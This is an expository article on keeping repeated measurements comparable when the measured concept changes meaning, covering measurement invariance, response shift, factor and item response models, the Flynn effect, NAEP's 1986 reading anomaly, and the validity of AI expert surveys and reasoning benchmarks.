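# Keeping repeated measurements comparable when the concept they measure changes meaning

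## Repeated measurement and the problem of changing concepts

Repeated measurement means giving the same survey or test several times and using the difference between the scores to measure change. Governments track crime and public opinion this way, schools track reading ability, and artificial intelligence (AI) researchers track the abilities of their systems. The method assumes that the questions keep measuring the same thing. If the central concept changes meaning between measurements, the scores can differ even though the people measured have not changed, and a real change in those people can leave the scores the same.

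Britain's driving test is an example. The government's *History of road safety, The Highway Code and the driving test* gives pass rates of 63% in 1935, when the test began, 50% in 1950 and 46% in 2009. The *UK driving test data page* from the RAC, a motoring organisation, gives 48.2% for 2024. According to the government's history, road deaths fell from 7,343 in the mid-1930s, when 2.4 million vehicles were in use, to 2,538 in 2008, when there were 26.5 million. Better cars and roads must account for some of that fall, but few people would take the pass rates as evidence that Britons drove better in 1935.

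Psychometrics, the study of psychological and educational measurement, has terms for the parts of such a case. The *construct* is the concept being measured, here driving competence. The *instrument* is everything that produces the score: the route, the manoeuvres, the instructions, the examiner and the rule for counting faults. An *item* is one question or task within the instrument, such as the emergency stop, and a *wave* is one round of measurement, such as a single year's tests. Examiners can't observe competence directly, so statisticians treat it as a *latent trait*, an unobserved level that they use a model to estimate from each candidate's performance on the items.

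It also matters whom researchers measure in each wave. In a *panel* they return to the same people, while in a *repeated cross-section* they draw a new sample from the population each time. The driving test resembles a repeated cross-section, since most candidates each year are new. Menard (2008), in *Longitudinal research design and analysis*, gives the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes, as an example of the repeated cross-section. He classes the National Crime Victimization Survey as a revolving panel, a mixed design in which researchers replace part of the sample at intervals.

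A repeated cross-section shows only how the average moved, while a panel also shows how many individuals moved and in which direction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a panel's forecasts, made in summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, of how large AI's impact on society would be by 2040. The top level of the scale, 10, stands for an impact as momentous as the rise of humans. Among the experts who answered both times, the average rose from 7.86 to 8.06. Two separate samples would have shown that small rise, but not that 15% of participants raised their forecast by more than a point, 11% lowered theirs by more than a point, and the rest stayed within a point of their first answer.

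Panels have their own difficulties, which Hillygus and Snell (2017) say include attrition (the loss of members between waves) and a tension between continuity and innovation in the questionnaire. Researchers want to keep old questions so they can compare results over time, but also to replace questions that have become less relevant. This tension is just as real in repeated cross-sections.

### Why a score moves

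An average score can change between waves because the thing measured changed, because the concept changed, because the instrument or the scorer changed, or because researchers measured different people. The history of the driving test probably includes a mixture of all four.

The pass rate may have changed because candidates became better or worse drivers, which is what most readers of a pass rate want to know about. But the authorities also kept changing the test. They dropped arm signals in 1975. In 1996 they moved questions about the Highway Code, the official rules of the road, from the practical test to a separate theory test. In 1999 they lengthened the practical test and made 16 driving faults enough to fail a candidate. Examiner training changed too. Until 1959 examiners learned on the job, while by 1976 new recruits had four weeks of training. Any of these changes could have shifted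 the pass rate even if every candidate drove exactly as before.

The candidates also changed. When the test became compulsory in June 1935, it applied to anyone who had started driving since April 1934, so some of the first candidates may have had a year's practice on the road. More recently, the mix of cars has changed. The AA's *Automatic driving tests hit record high as EV transition reshapes learner market* (2026) reports that automatics accounted for about 4% of car driving tests in 2007/08 and 29.4% in 2025/26. Suppose, using invented rates, that 50% of candidates in manual cars and 40% of those in automatics pass in both years. The growth in automatics alone would then lower the overall pass rate from 49.6% to 47.1%, though neither group drove any worse.

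Changes in the concept are harder to identify. Since 2008 examiners have assessed "eco-safe" driving, since 2010 candidates have had to drive for ten minutes making their own decisions, and since 2017 they have had to follow directions from a sat nav. These appear to be changes to the instrument, but they also reflect a different idea of what a competent driver does. People who regard fuel economy as part of good driving will see the modern test as a fuller measure of the old construct, while others will see it as a measure of a new one, and the pass rates cannot settle the disagreement.

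A concept can also change while the instrument stays the same. Lugtig (2012), in *I think I know what you did last summer*, describes a small study carried out with Hennie Boeije and Gerty Lensvelt-Mulders at Utrecht University. They asked first-year psychology students to rate 18 statements about their reasons for studying, once in the first week of the academic year and again about six months later. For each statement they estimated a factor loading, which measures how closely the answers follow the underlying trait, with 1 as a perfect match. The loading of "I want to understand the subjects" rose from 0.56 to 0.78, and the loading of a statement about wanting teachers to think well of you rose from 0.11 to 0.40. The loading of "I feel ashamed if I don't" fell from 0.67 to 0.51. Motivation to study had come to consist of somewhat different things, although the wording of the statements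 had not changed.

Interviews with four students in each wave suggested why. In the first weeks, the students could hardly tell whether the subject was interesting because they had no experience of studying it. By the spring, they were choosing a specialism and had a clearer idea of what they wanted. A rise in the average motivation score over those months would have been hard to interpret, because some of it could have come from students working out what the questions meant for them.

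The study's statistical model, which separated internal from external motives, fitted the answers rather poorly in both waves. The analysis also used 261 students in the first wave and only 196 in the second, so part of the shift could reflect which students stayed, although Lugtig found no large differences between those who left and those who remained. Still, the result is not unusual. Lugtig cites a 2008 review by Schmitt and Kuljanin of 75 papers that tested for *measurement invariance*, the condition that people with the same level of a latent trait give the same distribution of item scores in every wave or group. Full invariance seldom held. In health research, where patients rate their own condition before and after treatment, a change in the meaning of these ratings is called *response shift*.

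### The arithmetic of a single item

Item response theory (IRT), the family of statistical models behind many large educational tests, makes the difficulty precise. It gives the chance that a person succeeds on an item, or, in an attitude survey, agrees with a statement. A common version, which Edwards and Wirth (2010), in *It's all just equating*, present as the two-parameter logistic model, is

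P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here P is the probability of success and θ (theta) is the person's latent trait. The item's difficulty, b, is on the same scale as θ. Its discrimination, a, is how sharply the item separates people just above that difficulty from people just below it. The function exp raises the constant e, about 2.718, to the power in the brackets.

If an item has discrimination a = 1 and a person's trait lies one unit above its difficulty, so that θ − b = 1, then P = 1/(1 + exp(−1)), or about 0.73. When θ equals b, P is 0.50 whatever the value of a. Doubling the discrimination to a = 2 raises P for the first person from 0.73 to 0.88, and lowers it for someone one unit below the difficulty from 0.27 to 0.12.

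The formula depends only on the difference between the trait and the difficulty. Suppose the success rate of comparable candidates on the emergency stop falls from 73% to 50% between two waves. The candidates may have lost one unit of ability, or the item may have become one unit harder, perhaps because examiners now expect a quicker reaction. The equation fits both explanations equally well. Adding more items does not remove the ambiguity, because adding the same number to every θ and every b leaves all the predicted probabilities unchanged. To measure change from the scores, a researcher has to assume that something stayed the same, such as the difficulty of certain items or the ability of a certain group.

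A pass rate is an average over the candidates who take the test, so it changes when a new sample has a different mix of θ values, even if each person's trait and each item's parameters stay the same.

A change of concept is more fundamental than either, because θ then stands for one quantity in the first wave and another in the second. A researcher could fit the curve separately to each wave, get a good fit both times, and still have no common scale on which to subtract one result from the other. Shifts in a are one warning sign. An item that has become more central to the concept will separate respondents with high θ from those with low θ more sharply than before, and one that has become less central will do so less sharply. Factor loadings are closely related to a, so the changes in the Utrecht students' loadings matter more here than any changes in their average answers.

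### Two cases from artificial intelligence

Researchers have spent half a century asking AI experts when machines will match human workers. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) reports that most respondents to a 1973 survey by Michie thought something like human-level machine intelligence was 50 years or more away. Katja Grace and her collaborators asked AI researchers a nearly identical question in 2016, 2022 and 2023, in the Expert Survey on Progress in AI. They asked about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), defined as unaided machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that the combined forecasts gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2061 in the 2016 survey, by 2060 in 2022 and by 2047 in 2023. The last forecast moved thirteen years earlier within about fourteen months, a period that included the launch of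 ChatGPT. Respondents may have learned that AI was advancing faster than they had believed. They may also have begun to interpret "every task" differently, or "human workers", many of whom now had an AI system at hand. The Forecasting Research Institute addressed part of this second possibility by specifying human performance as of 2025 in its own definition of artificial general intelligence. The sample also changed, from authors at two publication venues in 2022 to authors at six in 2023, though Grace and colleagues saw no notable effect of this on opinion.

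The other case concerns tests of AI systems that all carry the label "reasoning". These tests, called benchmarks, consist of a set of tasks and a scoring rule. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 articles presenting benchmarks for language models and found that reasoning was the most common subject, at 18.5%. Across all subjects, 78.2% of the articles defined what they set out to measure, and the reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions to be contested. The second figure is approximate, because reviewers who coded the same paper agreed only moderately. One of their examples is GSM8K, which uses grade-school word problems to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning and counts an answer only if it exactly matches the correct one. As models approach full marks on a test like this, researchers write harder ones, often under the old label. A model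 may then solve nearly all of GSM8K but only a fifth of a later "reasoning" test. The lower score does not mean the model has got worse, and the two scores do not show how the tests are related or whether they measure the same thing. Adding more tests may not help. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) considers the hope that many flawed benchmarks of mathematical reasoning will together give a good estimate, by the law of large numbers. Averaging can cancel errors that vary at random from test to test, but if the tests measure different abilities, the average will still mix them.

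The expert surveys kept their wording, though its meaning may have changed. Makers of reasoning tests kept the word "reasoning" but replaced nearly everything it covered.

### The main responses

Researchers try to keep such series comparable in four main ways. They can ask identically worded questions in every wave. They can run a new version alongside the old one for a period or in part of the sample, and use this *bridge* to estimate how scores on one version convert to the scale of the other. They can keep a set of *anchor items* unchanged from each version to the next and use the results on those items to place both versions on one scale. Or they can ask respondents to rate *anchoring vignettes*, which are fixed descriptions of hypothetical cases, to see where each respondent draws the line between answer categories.

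## Telling real change from a change in what answers mean

Which of these methods will help depends on what has changed between the waves. Researchers in management, education and medicine each coined their own terms for the possible kinds of change.

### Names for the kinds of change

In 1976 Robert Golembiewski, Keith Billingsley and Samuel Yeager, who studied attempts to improve how organisations work, divided changes in questionnaire scores into alpha, beta and gamma change. Bedeian, Armenakis and Gibson (1980) explain the distinction in *The Measurement and Control of Beta Change* and reproduce a workplace survey question that can illustrate it. The question is to what extent people in a work group offer each other new ideas for solving job-related problems, answered on a scale from 1 to 5.

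Suppose an employee answers 2 in January and 3 in June. If her colleagues share more ideas, and she understands the question and uses the scale as she did before, the difference is *alpha change*, the real change that the survey is meant to measure. But perhaps her colleagues behave as they did in January, and she has spent the spring in a department where nobody speaks up. She may now give a 3 to behaviour she used to rate 2. This is *beta change*, a change in the standard by which a person rates something. Or a training course may have persuaded her that criticising a colleague's plan counts as offering an idea. That would be *gamma change*, a change in the concept itself. Bedeian and colleagues call a difference alpha change only when a researcher has ruled out beta and gamma change.

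Medical researchers noticed the problem when patients with life-threatening diseases reported a stable or even improving quality of life. *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes* (Vanier, Oort and colleagues, 2021) describes how Mirjam Sprangers and Carolyn Schwartz traced this change in what answers mean, called response shift, to three causes: recalibration, reprioritization and reconceptualization.

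One patient can show all three kinds of change. A woman with chronic back pain rates it 5 out of 10, where 10 is the worst pain she can imagine. Then she has a kidney stone, learns what severe pain is like, and afterwards rates the same backache 3. This is *recalibration*, a change in her internal standard. She also scores her physical functioning 4 and her social life 8, and weighs them equally to rate her overall quality of life 6. A year later both scores are the same, but she now gives her social life three times as much weight as her physical functioning, so her overall rating rises to 7. This is *reprioritization*, a change in the importance of the construct's parts. Finally, she rates her mental health 7, based only on her mood. After a period of depression, she comes to see exhaustion, which she used to consider physical, as part of mental health. Her mood has returned to 7 and her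 energy is 3, the same as before the depression. She weighs them equally, so her answer is now 5. This is *reconceptualization*, a change in how she defines the construct.

Recalibration corresponds to beta change and reconceptualization to gamma change, while the older scheme has no separate name for reprioritization. The patient's ratings moved down, up and down again, though her back, social life, mood and energy stayed the same each time. Response shift can therefore hide a real improvement as easily as it can create an apparent one.

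### The factor model and the levels of invariance

A single rating gives no hint of which kind of change has occurred. Several items that measure the same construct can, because a change in one person's or one population's trait should show up in all of them in a predictable way. Factor analysis expresses the prediction as

x = τ + λη + ε

Here x is a respondent's score on one item, and η (eta) is the latent trait, which corresponds to θ in item response theory. The loading, λ (lambda), is how many points the expected score rises per unit of the trait. The intercept, τ (tau), is the expected score of someone whose trait is zero, and ε (epsilon) is the part of the score that the trait does not explain. Each item has its own intercept and loading. On an item with an intercept of 3 and a loading of 0.5, a person with a trait of 2 should score about 4. The intercept corresponds to difficulty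 in item response theory, but a higher intercept means an easier item.

If κ (kappa) stands for the average trait in a wave, and the errors average out to zero, the average score on an item is τ + λκ. Using subscripts for the two waves, the change in that average is

(τ₂ − τ₁) + (λ₂κ₂ − λ₁κ₁)

When the intercept and the loading both stay the same, the change in scores reduces to λ(κ₂ − κ₁), which is the change in the trait multiplied by a constant. If the intercept or the loading shifts, the change in scores also includes the effect of that shift.

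Statisticians distinguish several levels of measurement invariance by how much of the model stays the same. The table follows *Measurement invariance in the social sciences* (Leitgöb, Seddig and colleagues, 2023), which mainly covers comparisons between countries but applies the same levels to comparisons over time.

| Level | What stays the same in every wave | What researchers can compare over time |
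|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items belong to which trait | Nothing yet |
| Metric | The loadings as well | How strongly the trait is related to other things, such as age |
| Scalar | The intercepts as well | Those relationships and the average trait |
| Strict | The error variances as well | The same as for scalar invariance |

Metric invariance is not enough for comparing averages. Equal loadings guarantee that the units are the same size, but the intercepts must also be equal to guarantee that the zero has not moved. For example, a degree Celsius is the same size as a kelvin, but the two scales put zero in different places. An engineer can use either scale to measure how much a steel rail expands per degree, but can't find how much the temperature changed by subtracting a morning reading in Celsius from an afternoon reading in kelvins.

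Only strict invariance ensures that people with the same trait level also give equally scattered answers. Leitgöb and colleagues note that most applied studies do not test for it, because researchers can compare trait averages without it.

To test whether answers have changed meaning, a researcher first fits a model in which each wave has its own loadings and intercepts, then forces the loadings to be equal across waves, then the intercepts, and checks at each stage how much worse the model fits. With a large sample, the chi-square test tends to reject these restrictions even when the differences between waves are trivial. Many researchers instead use the comparative fit index, which runs from 0 to 1, and accept a restriction if the index falls by no more than about 0.01, a rule of thumb based on simulations.

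Full invariance is rare, but Barbara Byrne and her co-authors suggested in 1989 that *partial invariance* may be enough, meaning that at least two items keep the same loadings and intercepts while the rest are free to change. The stable items fix the scale, and a second one is needed because a single item would have nothing to be checked against. Researchers disagree about whether two are enough. Leitgöb and colleagues cite studies by De Beuckelaer and Swinnen and by Steinmetz that found partial invariance insufficient, and a later simulation by Pokropek and others in which it worked well under a variety of conditions. Researchers who run a simulation know which items they kept stable, but in real data, two items that agree with each other may both be stable or may both have drifted by the same amount.

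### Oort's procedure

In 2005 Frans Oort connected the three kinds of response shift to particular parts of the factor model. Verdam, Oort and Sprangers (2021), in *Using structural equation modeling to investigate change and response shift*, explain his method with an imaginary group of cancer patients who answer nine items before chemotherapy and again at the end. Nausea, pain and fatigue measure physical health. Anxiety, sadness and happiness measure mental health, and relations with family, friends and colleagues measure social health.

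A change in an intercept indicates recalibration. If patients get used to feeling sick, they will report less nausea at the end of treatment than they would have reported at the start in the same physical condition, so the intercept for nausea falls. A change in the size of a loading indicates reprioritization. For example, the loading of anxiety on mental health might rise because uncertainty about the treatment now dominates how patients feel. A change in the pattern of loadings, where an item starts or stops being related to a trait, indicates reconceptualization. For example, relations with colleagues might gain a loading on physical health, in addition to the one on social health, if patients start to judge those relations by whether they are fit enough to work.

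The Utrecht students in Lugtig's study would fit this scheme. The higher loading of the statement about wanting to understand the subjects looks like reprioritization. The change in the loading of the statement about teachers' good opinion could even be reconceptualization, if the first loading was too small to distinguish from zero.

Oort's procedure has four steps:

1. Fit a factor model that describes the answers adequately in both waves, with the same items belonging to the same traits.
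2. Force every loading and intercept to be equal across the waves. If the model fits about as well as before, there is no sign of response shift.
3. If it fits clearly worse, release the restrictions one at a time to see which release improves the fit most. Keep that one and repeat the search until further releases no longer help.
4. Compare the average traits, κ₁ and κ₂, in the resulting model. Their difference is the estimate of true change.

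Comparing the estimates from the second and fourth steps shows how much the response shift matters. Verdam and colleagues point out that it may matter very little, because patients can recalibrate their pain ratings substantially while the estimated change in their physical health stays the same.

The third step is the weak point. Releasing the intercept for family relations might improve the fit as much as releasing the one for friendships, and either release might make the other unnecessary. The researcher has to choose on other grounds, such as how many patients are married, and different researchers may choose differently. Verdam and colleagues recommend trying several sequences of releases to see whether they lead to the same items.

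*Using structural equation modelling to detect measurement bias and response shift* (2010) applies a three-step version of the method to HIV/AIDS patients questioned four times at six-month intervals, and also discusses two statistical hazards. One is chance capitalisation, where a researcher who picks the largest of many differences in a single sample sometimes picks noise. The other is constraint interaction, where the conclusion about one parameter depends on which other parameters the model holds equal.

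Correctly detecting a change does not establish its cause. Suppose reported pain falls further than the other signs of physical health would predict. The patients may have grown accustomed to pain, which is recalibration as Sprangers and Schwartz meant it, or their doctors may have prescribed painkillers. The intercept changes in both cases, so researchers can tell them apart only if they know how the patients were treated.

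### A worked example and its limit

Suppose a scale has four items, each with an intercept of 3 and a loading of 1, and respondents' average trait is 0 in both waves. In the first wave, each item and the whole scale average 3. Before the second wave, respondents recalibrate on the first item only, which raises its intercept by 0.8. The item averages are now 3.8, 3, 3 and 3, and the scale average is 3.2. Someone who compared only the scale averages would report an improvement of 0.2, although the average trait has not changed.

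Suppose a researcher holds every item's intercept equal across the waves. Because the loadings are equal, the model can only produce the same rise on every item, and the best-fitting rise is 0.2. That is 0.6 too little for the first item and 0.2 too much for each of the others. The resulting poor fit is a sign that the intercepts should not all be held equal. When the researcher lets the first item's intercept vary, the remaining items show no change, so the model correctly estimates no change in the trait and a rise of 0.8 in that intercept.

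The same averages would also result if the trait had risen by 0.8, the amount the first item's average rose, and the intercepts of the other three items had each fallen by 0.8, from 3 to 2.2. Those items would still average 3, because 2.2 plus the trait's 0.8 is 3. The researcher prefers the earlier explanation because it requires one item to have changed instead of three. That is a reasonable assumption, but it would be wrong if most of the items had drifted together.

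If all four intercepts rise by 0.8 while the trait stays at 0, even that preference doesn't help. Every item average becomes 3.8, but a real rise of 0.8 in the trait would produce the same averages, as would a rise of 0.5 in the trait combined with a rise of 0.3 in every intercept. The model with equal intercepts fits perfectly and the overall test detects no response shift, so the researcher wrongly reports that the trait improved by 0.8.

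The reason lies in the formula for the average score. For any number c,

τ + λκ = (τ + cλ) + λ(κ − c)

An analyst can subtract c units from the average trait and add cλ to each intercept without changing any predicted average. The relationships among the items cannot resolve this ambiguity, because intercepts do not affect them. Similarly, if every loading grows by the same factor, the relationships among the items look as they would if respondents had come to differ more in the trait. A larger sample makes the estimates more precise but does not remove the ambiguity. The same is true of the shift in every θ and every b in the item response model.

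This equivalence is exact only when the intercepts change in proportion to the loadings. When they don't, the model's poor fit can lead the researcher to an even more mistaken conclusion. Suppose the fourth item has a loading of 0.5, the others still have loadings of 1, and every intercept again rises by 0.8 with no change in the trait. A real rise of 0.8 in the trait would have raised the fourth item by only 0.4, so the model with equal intercepts no longer fits. The simplest repair is to let the fourth intercept differ between occasions. The researcher then concludes that the trait rose by 0.8 and that only the fourth item drifted, upwards by 0.4, although the trait did not change and every item drifted by 0.8.

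Such changes are plausible whenever respondents revise a general standard rather than their view of one question. If people come to expect better health, for example, they may rate their sleep, energy and mobility lower all at once. The method is best at detecting changes limited to a few items, but a change in the meaning of the whole construct may well affect them all. A survey with a single question is even less able to detect such a change, because it has only one average from which to estimate both τ and λκ.

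Newer statistical methods don't require loadings and intercepts to be exactly equal, but they need other assumptions. Leitgöb and colleagues describe a Bayesian approach that allows each loading or intercept to differ slightly between groups or waves. The analyst specifies in advance how large the differences are likely to be, for instance with a variance of 0.01, which puts about 95% of them within 0.2 of zero. This works well when there are many small differences that cancel out. When the differences are large or systematic, the method pulls the deviating items towards the average and distorts the estimates for the stable ones. Another approach, alignment, assumes that most parameters are the same everywhere and only a few differ. Neither assumption holds when every item has moved in the same direction.

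To get past this limit, researchers need information from outside the answers being compared, such as anchor items they have independent reasons to think are stable, or ratings of anchoring vignettes.

### Rising scores on intelligence tests

Invariance has been important in the long debate over intelligence tests. Average scores rose from one generation to the next in many countries during the twentieth century, a trend known as the Flynn effect. Psychologists disagree over whether later generations were more intelligent or merely better at taking the tests.

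*Are intelligence tests measurement invariant over time?* (Wicherts, Dolan and colleagues, 2004) examined five intelligence tests, each given to an earlier and a later cohort. The cohorts were Dutch adults, Dutch secondary-school students, younger Dutch children, Danish military draftees and Estonian schoolchildren. The interval between cohorts ranged from about ten years for the Danes to more than sixty for the Estonians. In the factor model, an intelligence test's subtests, such as vocabulary or arithmetic, take the place of items, and the latent traits are the abilities the subtests have in common. If the tests were invariant, a researcher could attribute the gains in scores between cohorts to increases in those abilities.

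On some subtests, but not all, members of the earlier and later cohorts with the same latent abilities would be expected to get different scores. The worked example has the same pattern, in which one intercept changed and the others did not. A subtest could become easier for people with the same latent abilities if, for example, schools began teaching its material, or if later cohorts were more willing to guess when they did not know the answer.

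The result means that the whole gain cannot be read as a rise in the abilities the tests were designed to measure. Those abilities may still have risen, since a real increase and a change in particular subtests can occur together. *Comparability of IQ scores over time* (2009) added a third Estonian cohort, bringing the total to 2,173 students tested in 1933/36, 1997/98 and 2006. Scores rose by 0.79 standard deviations, or about 12 IQ points, over the whole period. Of this, 0.16 standard deviations came in the last eight years, roughly double the earlier annual rate. But the test was again not strictly invariant, and the paper concludes that the IQ scores of different cohorts are not directly comparable. The apparent acceleration is therefore hard to interpret, because a modest drift in a few subtests could account for a good part of a change as small as 0.16.

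Even if the scores had passed the invariance tests, the gain might not have been an increase in ability. If growing familiarity with taking tests had raised scores on every subtest in proportion to its loading, the analysis would have found invariance, and the gain would have looked like an increase in ability. Evidence against invariance is therefore more informative than evidence for it, because it shows that something other than the common abilities has changed, whereas evidence for invariance cannot rule out a proportional shift of this kind.

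### Asking people to re-rate their past

Researchers can ask respondents directly about the past instead of inferring a change of standard from the pattern of answers. George Howard and colleagues introduced the term "response shift" in 1979 after evaluating a programme intended to make people less dogmatic. Participants rated themselves as more dogmatic afterwards, but said in interviews that the programme was beneficial. Howard argued that their standards had changed. Someone who has learned to recognise dogmatism may rate herself as more dogmatic without having become so.

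To test this, he added a third rating, the *then-test*. Immediately after the second measurement, participants rate how they were at the time of the first, presumably by the same standard they have just used. Suppose a participant rates her dogmatism 4 before the programme and 5 after it, then looks back and rates her starting level 7. Her first two ratings show a rise of one point, but the two she made after the programme show a fall of two. The three-point difference between the then-test and her original rating is the estimate of recalibration.

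The then-test depends on people remembering their earlier state accurately, and they may not. According to the implicit theory of change, people infer their earlier state from their present one and from whether they think they should have changed. Suppose someone rates her skill at public speaking 5 before a course and 5 after it, and neither her skill nor her standards have changed. Because she expects courses to work, she decides that she must have started at 3. The then-test yields an improvement of two points and a recalibration of two points, and both are false. Someone who truly improved by two points while becoming two points stricter would give the same three ratings.

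Sébille, Lix and colleagues (2021), in *Critical examination of current response shift methods*, list further difficulties. To justify the effort they have put in, or to please the researcher, people may exaggerate how bad things used to be. The analysis also uses group averages, so it assumes that most respondents have shifted in the same direction. If half have become two points stricter and half two points more lenient, the average recalibration is zero. In a series that runs for decades, panel respondents would also have to recall how they felt many years ago, and most respondents in a repeated cross-section never gave an earlier rating.

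Bedeian and colleagues proposed a method that doesn't rely on memory. At each wave, respondents rate both how things are and how they would like them to be, and the researcher uses the ideal ratings to work out how each respondent's scale has moved. If someone's ideal ratings have all gone up by one point, the researcher adds a point to her earlier ratings of actual conditions before comparing them with her later ones. An actual rating that went from 2 to 3 would then count as no change. The method assumes that ideals stay the same, but people do change their minds about what they want. Bedeian and colleagues classify a change of ideal as gamma change, which they try to detect by checking whether the earlier and later ideal ratings are still well correlated. But if someone simply came to want one more point of everything, the correlation would stay perfect, and the researcher would mistake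 her higher ideals for a shift in her scale.

In other methods, patients say more openly what quality of life means to them. In the Schedule for the Evaluation of Individual Quality of Life, patients name the five areas of life that matter most to them, rate how well each is going, and divide 100 points among them by importance. If a patient gives work 40 points one year and 10 the next, her answers show reprioritization, and a change in the areas she names suggests reconceptualization. But the method cannot detect recalibration. Interviewers can also ask patients directly whether "a good day" means something different now than it did a year ago, though this again relies on memory.

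Sébille and colleagues compared 11 methods and found none that was best overall. Only six distinguish change in the scores from change in the construct the scores are meant to measure. The methods also define response shift differently, so two studies that report it may have found different things. For a long-running survey, the factor model is usually the most practical choice because it needs no extra questions and works on existing data, provided each wave measured the construct with several items.

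### Response shift as an outcome

Response shift can be beneficial, although most of this work treats it as distortion to detect and remove. A patient who has lost some mobility and found more satisfaction in her friendships has adapted to her circumstances, which is often what doctors and psychologists hope to achieve. Verdam and colleagues say that response shift can often be a beneficial effect of treatment or of time. Bedeian and colleagues make a similar point about gamma change. An organisation may want its managers to share a new understanding of "peer leadership" before they evaluate their staff. A training course that changes what they mean by the term has then succeeded, and subtracting such a change from the results would leave out the benefit.

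Vanier and colleagues also object to calling response shift measurement error, because they consider such error random and response shift systematic. A shared change of standard does not cancel out in a large sample, as random errors tend to. Vanier and colleagues define response shift as an effect that occurs whenever the change in the construct does not fully explain the change in the scores. Under this definition, whether a change counts as response shift depends on what researchers set out to measure.

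The objection is persuasive for some constructs and not for others. If the aim is to measure how satisfied people are with their lives, their priorities are part of what is being measured. The patient whose overall rating rose from 6 to 7 when she began to care more about her friends really is more satisfied, so her score needs no correction. But if a hospital wants to know whether an operation restored movement, or a health ministry wants to know whether the population is in less pain than it was twenty years ago, a change in people's standards distorts the comparison. The ministry's figures would show the woman with the kidney stone as someone whose back pain improved from 5 to 3. Researchers need to decide which kind of construct they are measuring before they see the results, because afterwards it is too easy to classify a shift as an outcome or a distortion according to whether they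 welcome it.

Where the answers allow it, researchers can also report separately how much of a change came from the trait and how much from a new standard for answering. In the worked example with one drifting item, the scale rose by 0.2, entirely because of the new standard on that item. Someone who values the new standard for its own sake has good reason to want the 0.2 reported, but no good reason to want it described as a rise in the trait.

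## Keeping the wording fixed

The simplest way to keep a series comparable is to ask exactly the same question in every wave. Survey researchers often credit the maxim "if you want to measure change, don't change the measure" to the American sociologist Otis Dudley Duncan. *Rethinking “Standardization” in Testing* (2025) describes it as the general adage of the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which has tested samples of American schoolchildren since 1969.

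The maxim depends on a short argument:

1. The same words, presented in the same way, are the same stimulus.
2. People in every wave understand the same stimulus as the same question.
3. So if comparable samples answer differently, the thing the question measures has changed.

Even when researchers manage to keep a questionnaire the same, which is harder than it sounds, they can't control how people understand it.

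### The reading anomaly of 1986

Much of the maxim's authority comes from NAEP's 1986 reading assessment. The Educational Testing Service, which ran NAEP, reused questions from 1984. *The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly* (Beaton, Ferris and colleagues, 1988) describes a substantial apparent fall in performance among 9- and 17-year-olds and a slight improvement among 13-year-olds. *Future of NAEP Long-Term Trend Assessments* (Haertel, 2016) calls the fall among 17-year-olds so drastic that it was not credible. NAEP delayed the results, and its executive director, Archie Lapointe, called them "a real mystery" in *Drop in Scores On Reading Test Baffles Experts* (Rothman, 1988).

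The 1986 test used the same questions as the 1984 test but presented them differently. Mazzeo and von Davier list the changes in *Review of the Programme for International Student Assessment (PISA) Test Design*. The designers regrouped the questions, so each one appeared alongside different questions and often in a new position. The 1984 booklets combined reading with writing, while the 1986 booklets combined it with mathematics, science and, for the oldest pupils, computing, history and literature. Each section ran one to two minutes longer and contained more questions. The ink colour and the line length of the reading passages also changed, and pupils filled in an oval instead of circling their answer.

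The first investigation ruled out mistakes in sampling, scaling and quality control. It could not measure the effect of the new design, because every pupil in 1984 had taken the old version and every pupil in 1986 had taken the new one. The observed fall therefore combined the effect of the design with any change in reading ability.

Experts could therefore disagree about whether the decline was real. *NAEP's 'Anomaly' Blamed on Changes In Test's Design* (Rothman, 1988) reports the findings of a 15-member panel that the US Education Department appointed. Most members blamed the design and administration of the test, and noted that pupils had also taken it 22 days earlier in the year and answered more background questions. They also suspected that the 1984 scores had been unusually high. New graduation requirements might have led more struggling students to drop out for a while, leaving a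 stronger group of 17-year-olds to take the test. Jeanne Chall, a reading specialist at Harvard, dissented, arguing that the decline was real and that a move away from phonics, the teaching of reading through letter sounds, may have harmed weaker 9-year-olds. Edward Haertel, the panel's chairman, replied that curricula don't change that fast.

In 1988, NAEP staff ran an experiment to measure how much the change in design had affected scores. At each age, they drew two randomly equivalent samples of pupils and tested one with the 1984 materials and procedures and the other with those of 1986. Both samples took the test in the same year, so any gap between them beyond chance had to come from the design. According to Mazzeo and von Davier, the gap ranged from 2 to 8 points depending on age, or 0.05 to 0.22 standard deviations. At ages 13 and 17, it was larger than any change in reading that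 NAEP had reported between 1971 and 1984.

Researchers could then subtract the design's estimated effect from the apparent change. *The Effect of Changes in the National Assessment* (Zwick, Beaton and colleagues, 1990) presents the analysis, and *‘Anomaly’ in 1986 Reading Results Is Reconfirmed* (Rothman, 1990) gives its main conclusions. Reading had declined slightly at all three ages between 1984 and 1986, and by 1988 it had returned to its 1984 level. Chall may therefore have been right that part of the fall was real, though a new curriculum seems an unlikely cause of a dip that disappeared within two years. The results for 13-year-olds are even more puzzling. Their unadjusted scores had risen slightly, so if their reading had declined, the new design must have raised their scores while it lowered those of the 17-year-olds. The analysts conceded that the results were "not fully understood",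 and NAEP again declined to report the 1986 scores.

The experiment separated the effect of the new design from the change in reading, but it did not isolate the effect of each design change, because each sample received either all of the old features or all of the new ones. Testing even four changes in every combination would have required sixteen groups of pupils at each age. Haertel writes that the problem may never be fully explained, but that investigators attributed much of it to changes in where the questions appeared and which other questions were near them.

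The 1990 report ends with its own version of the maxim. It also recommends that new items count towards long-range trends only after two consecutive assessments have used them. NAEP has since assumed that any change matters unless there is evidence that it doesn't, and for decades it kept one series nearly unchanged while a parallel series followed the modern curriculum.

This is strong evidence that even trivial-looking changes to a measure can ruin a comparison, but the experiment did not test whether an unchanged measure keeps results comparable over time. The two samples in 1988 took the test in the same year, after the same news and much the same schooling, so the experiment could not have detected a difference in how pupils of different years understand the same page.

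### Test questions that aged

Kolen, in *Issues in Phasing Out Trend NAEP*, recounts Rebecca Zwick's observation about a NAEP science item on acid rain, which pupils answered in 1978, 1982, 1986 and 1988. The item became easier, presumably because the news media had begun to cover acid rain rather than because pupils had learned more science. A correct answer in 1978 probably showed that a pupil had paid attention in science lessons, but by 1988 it might only have shown that the pupil's family watched the news.

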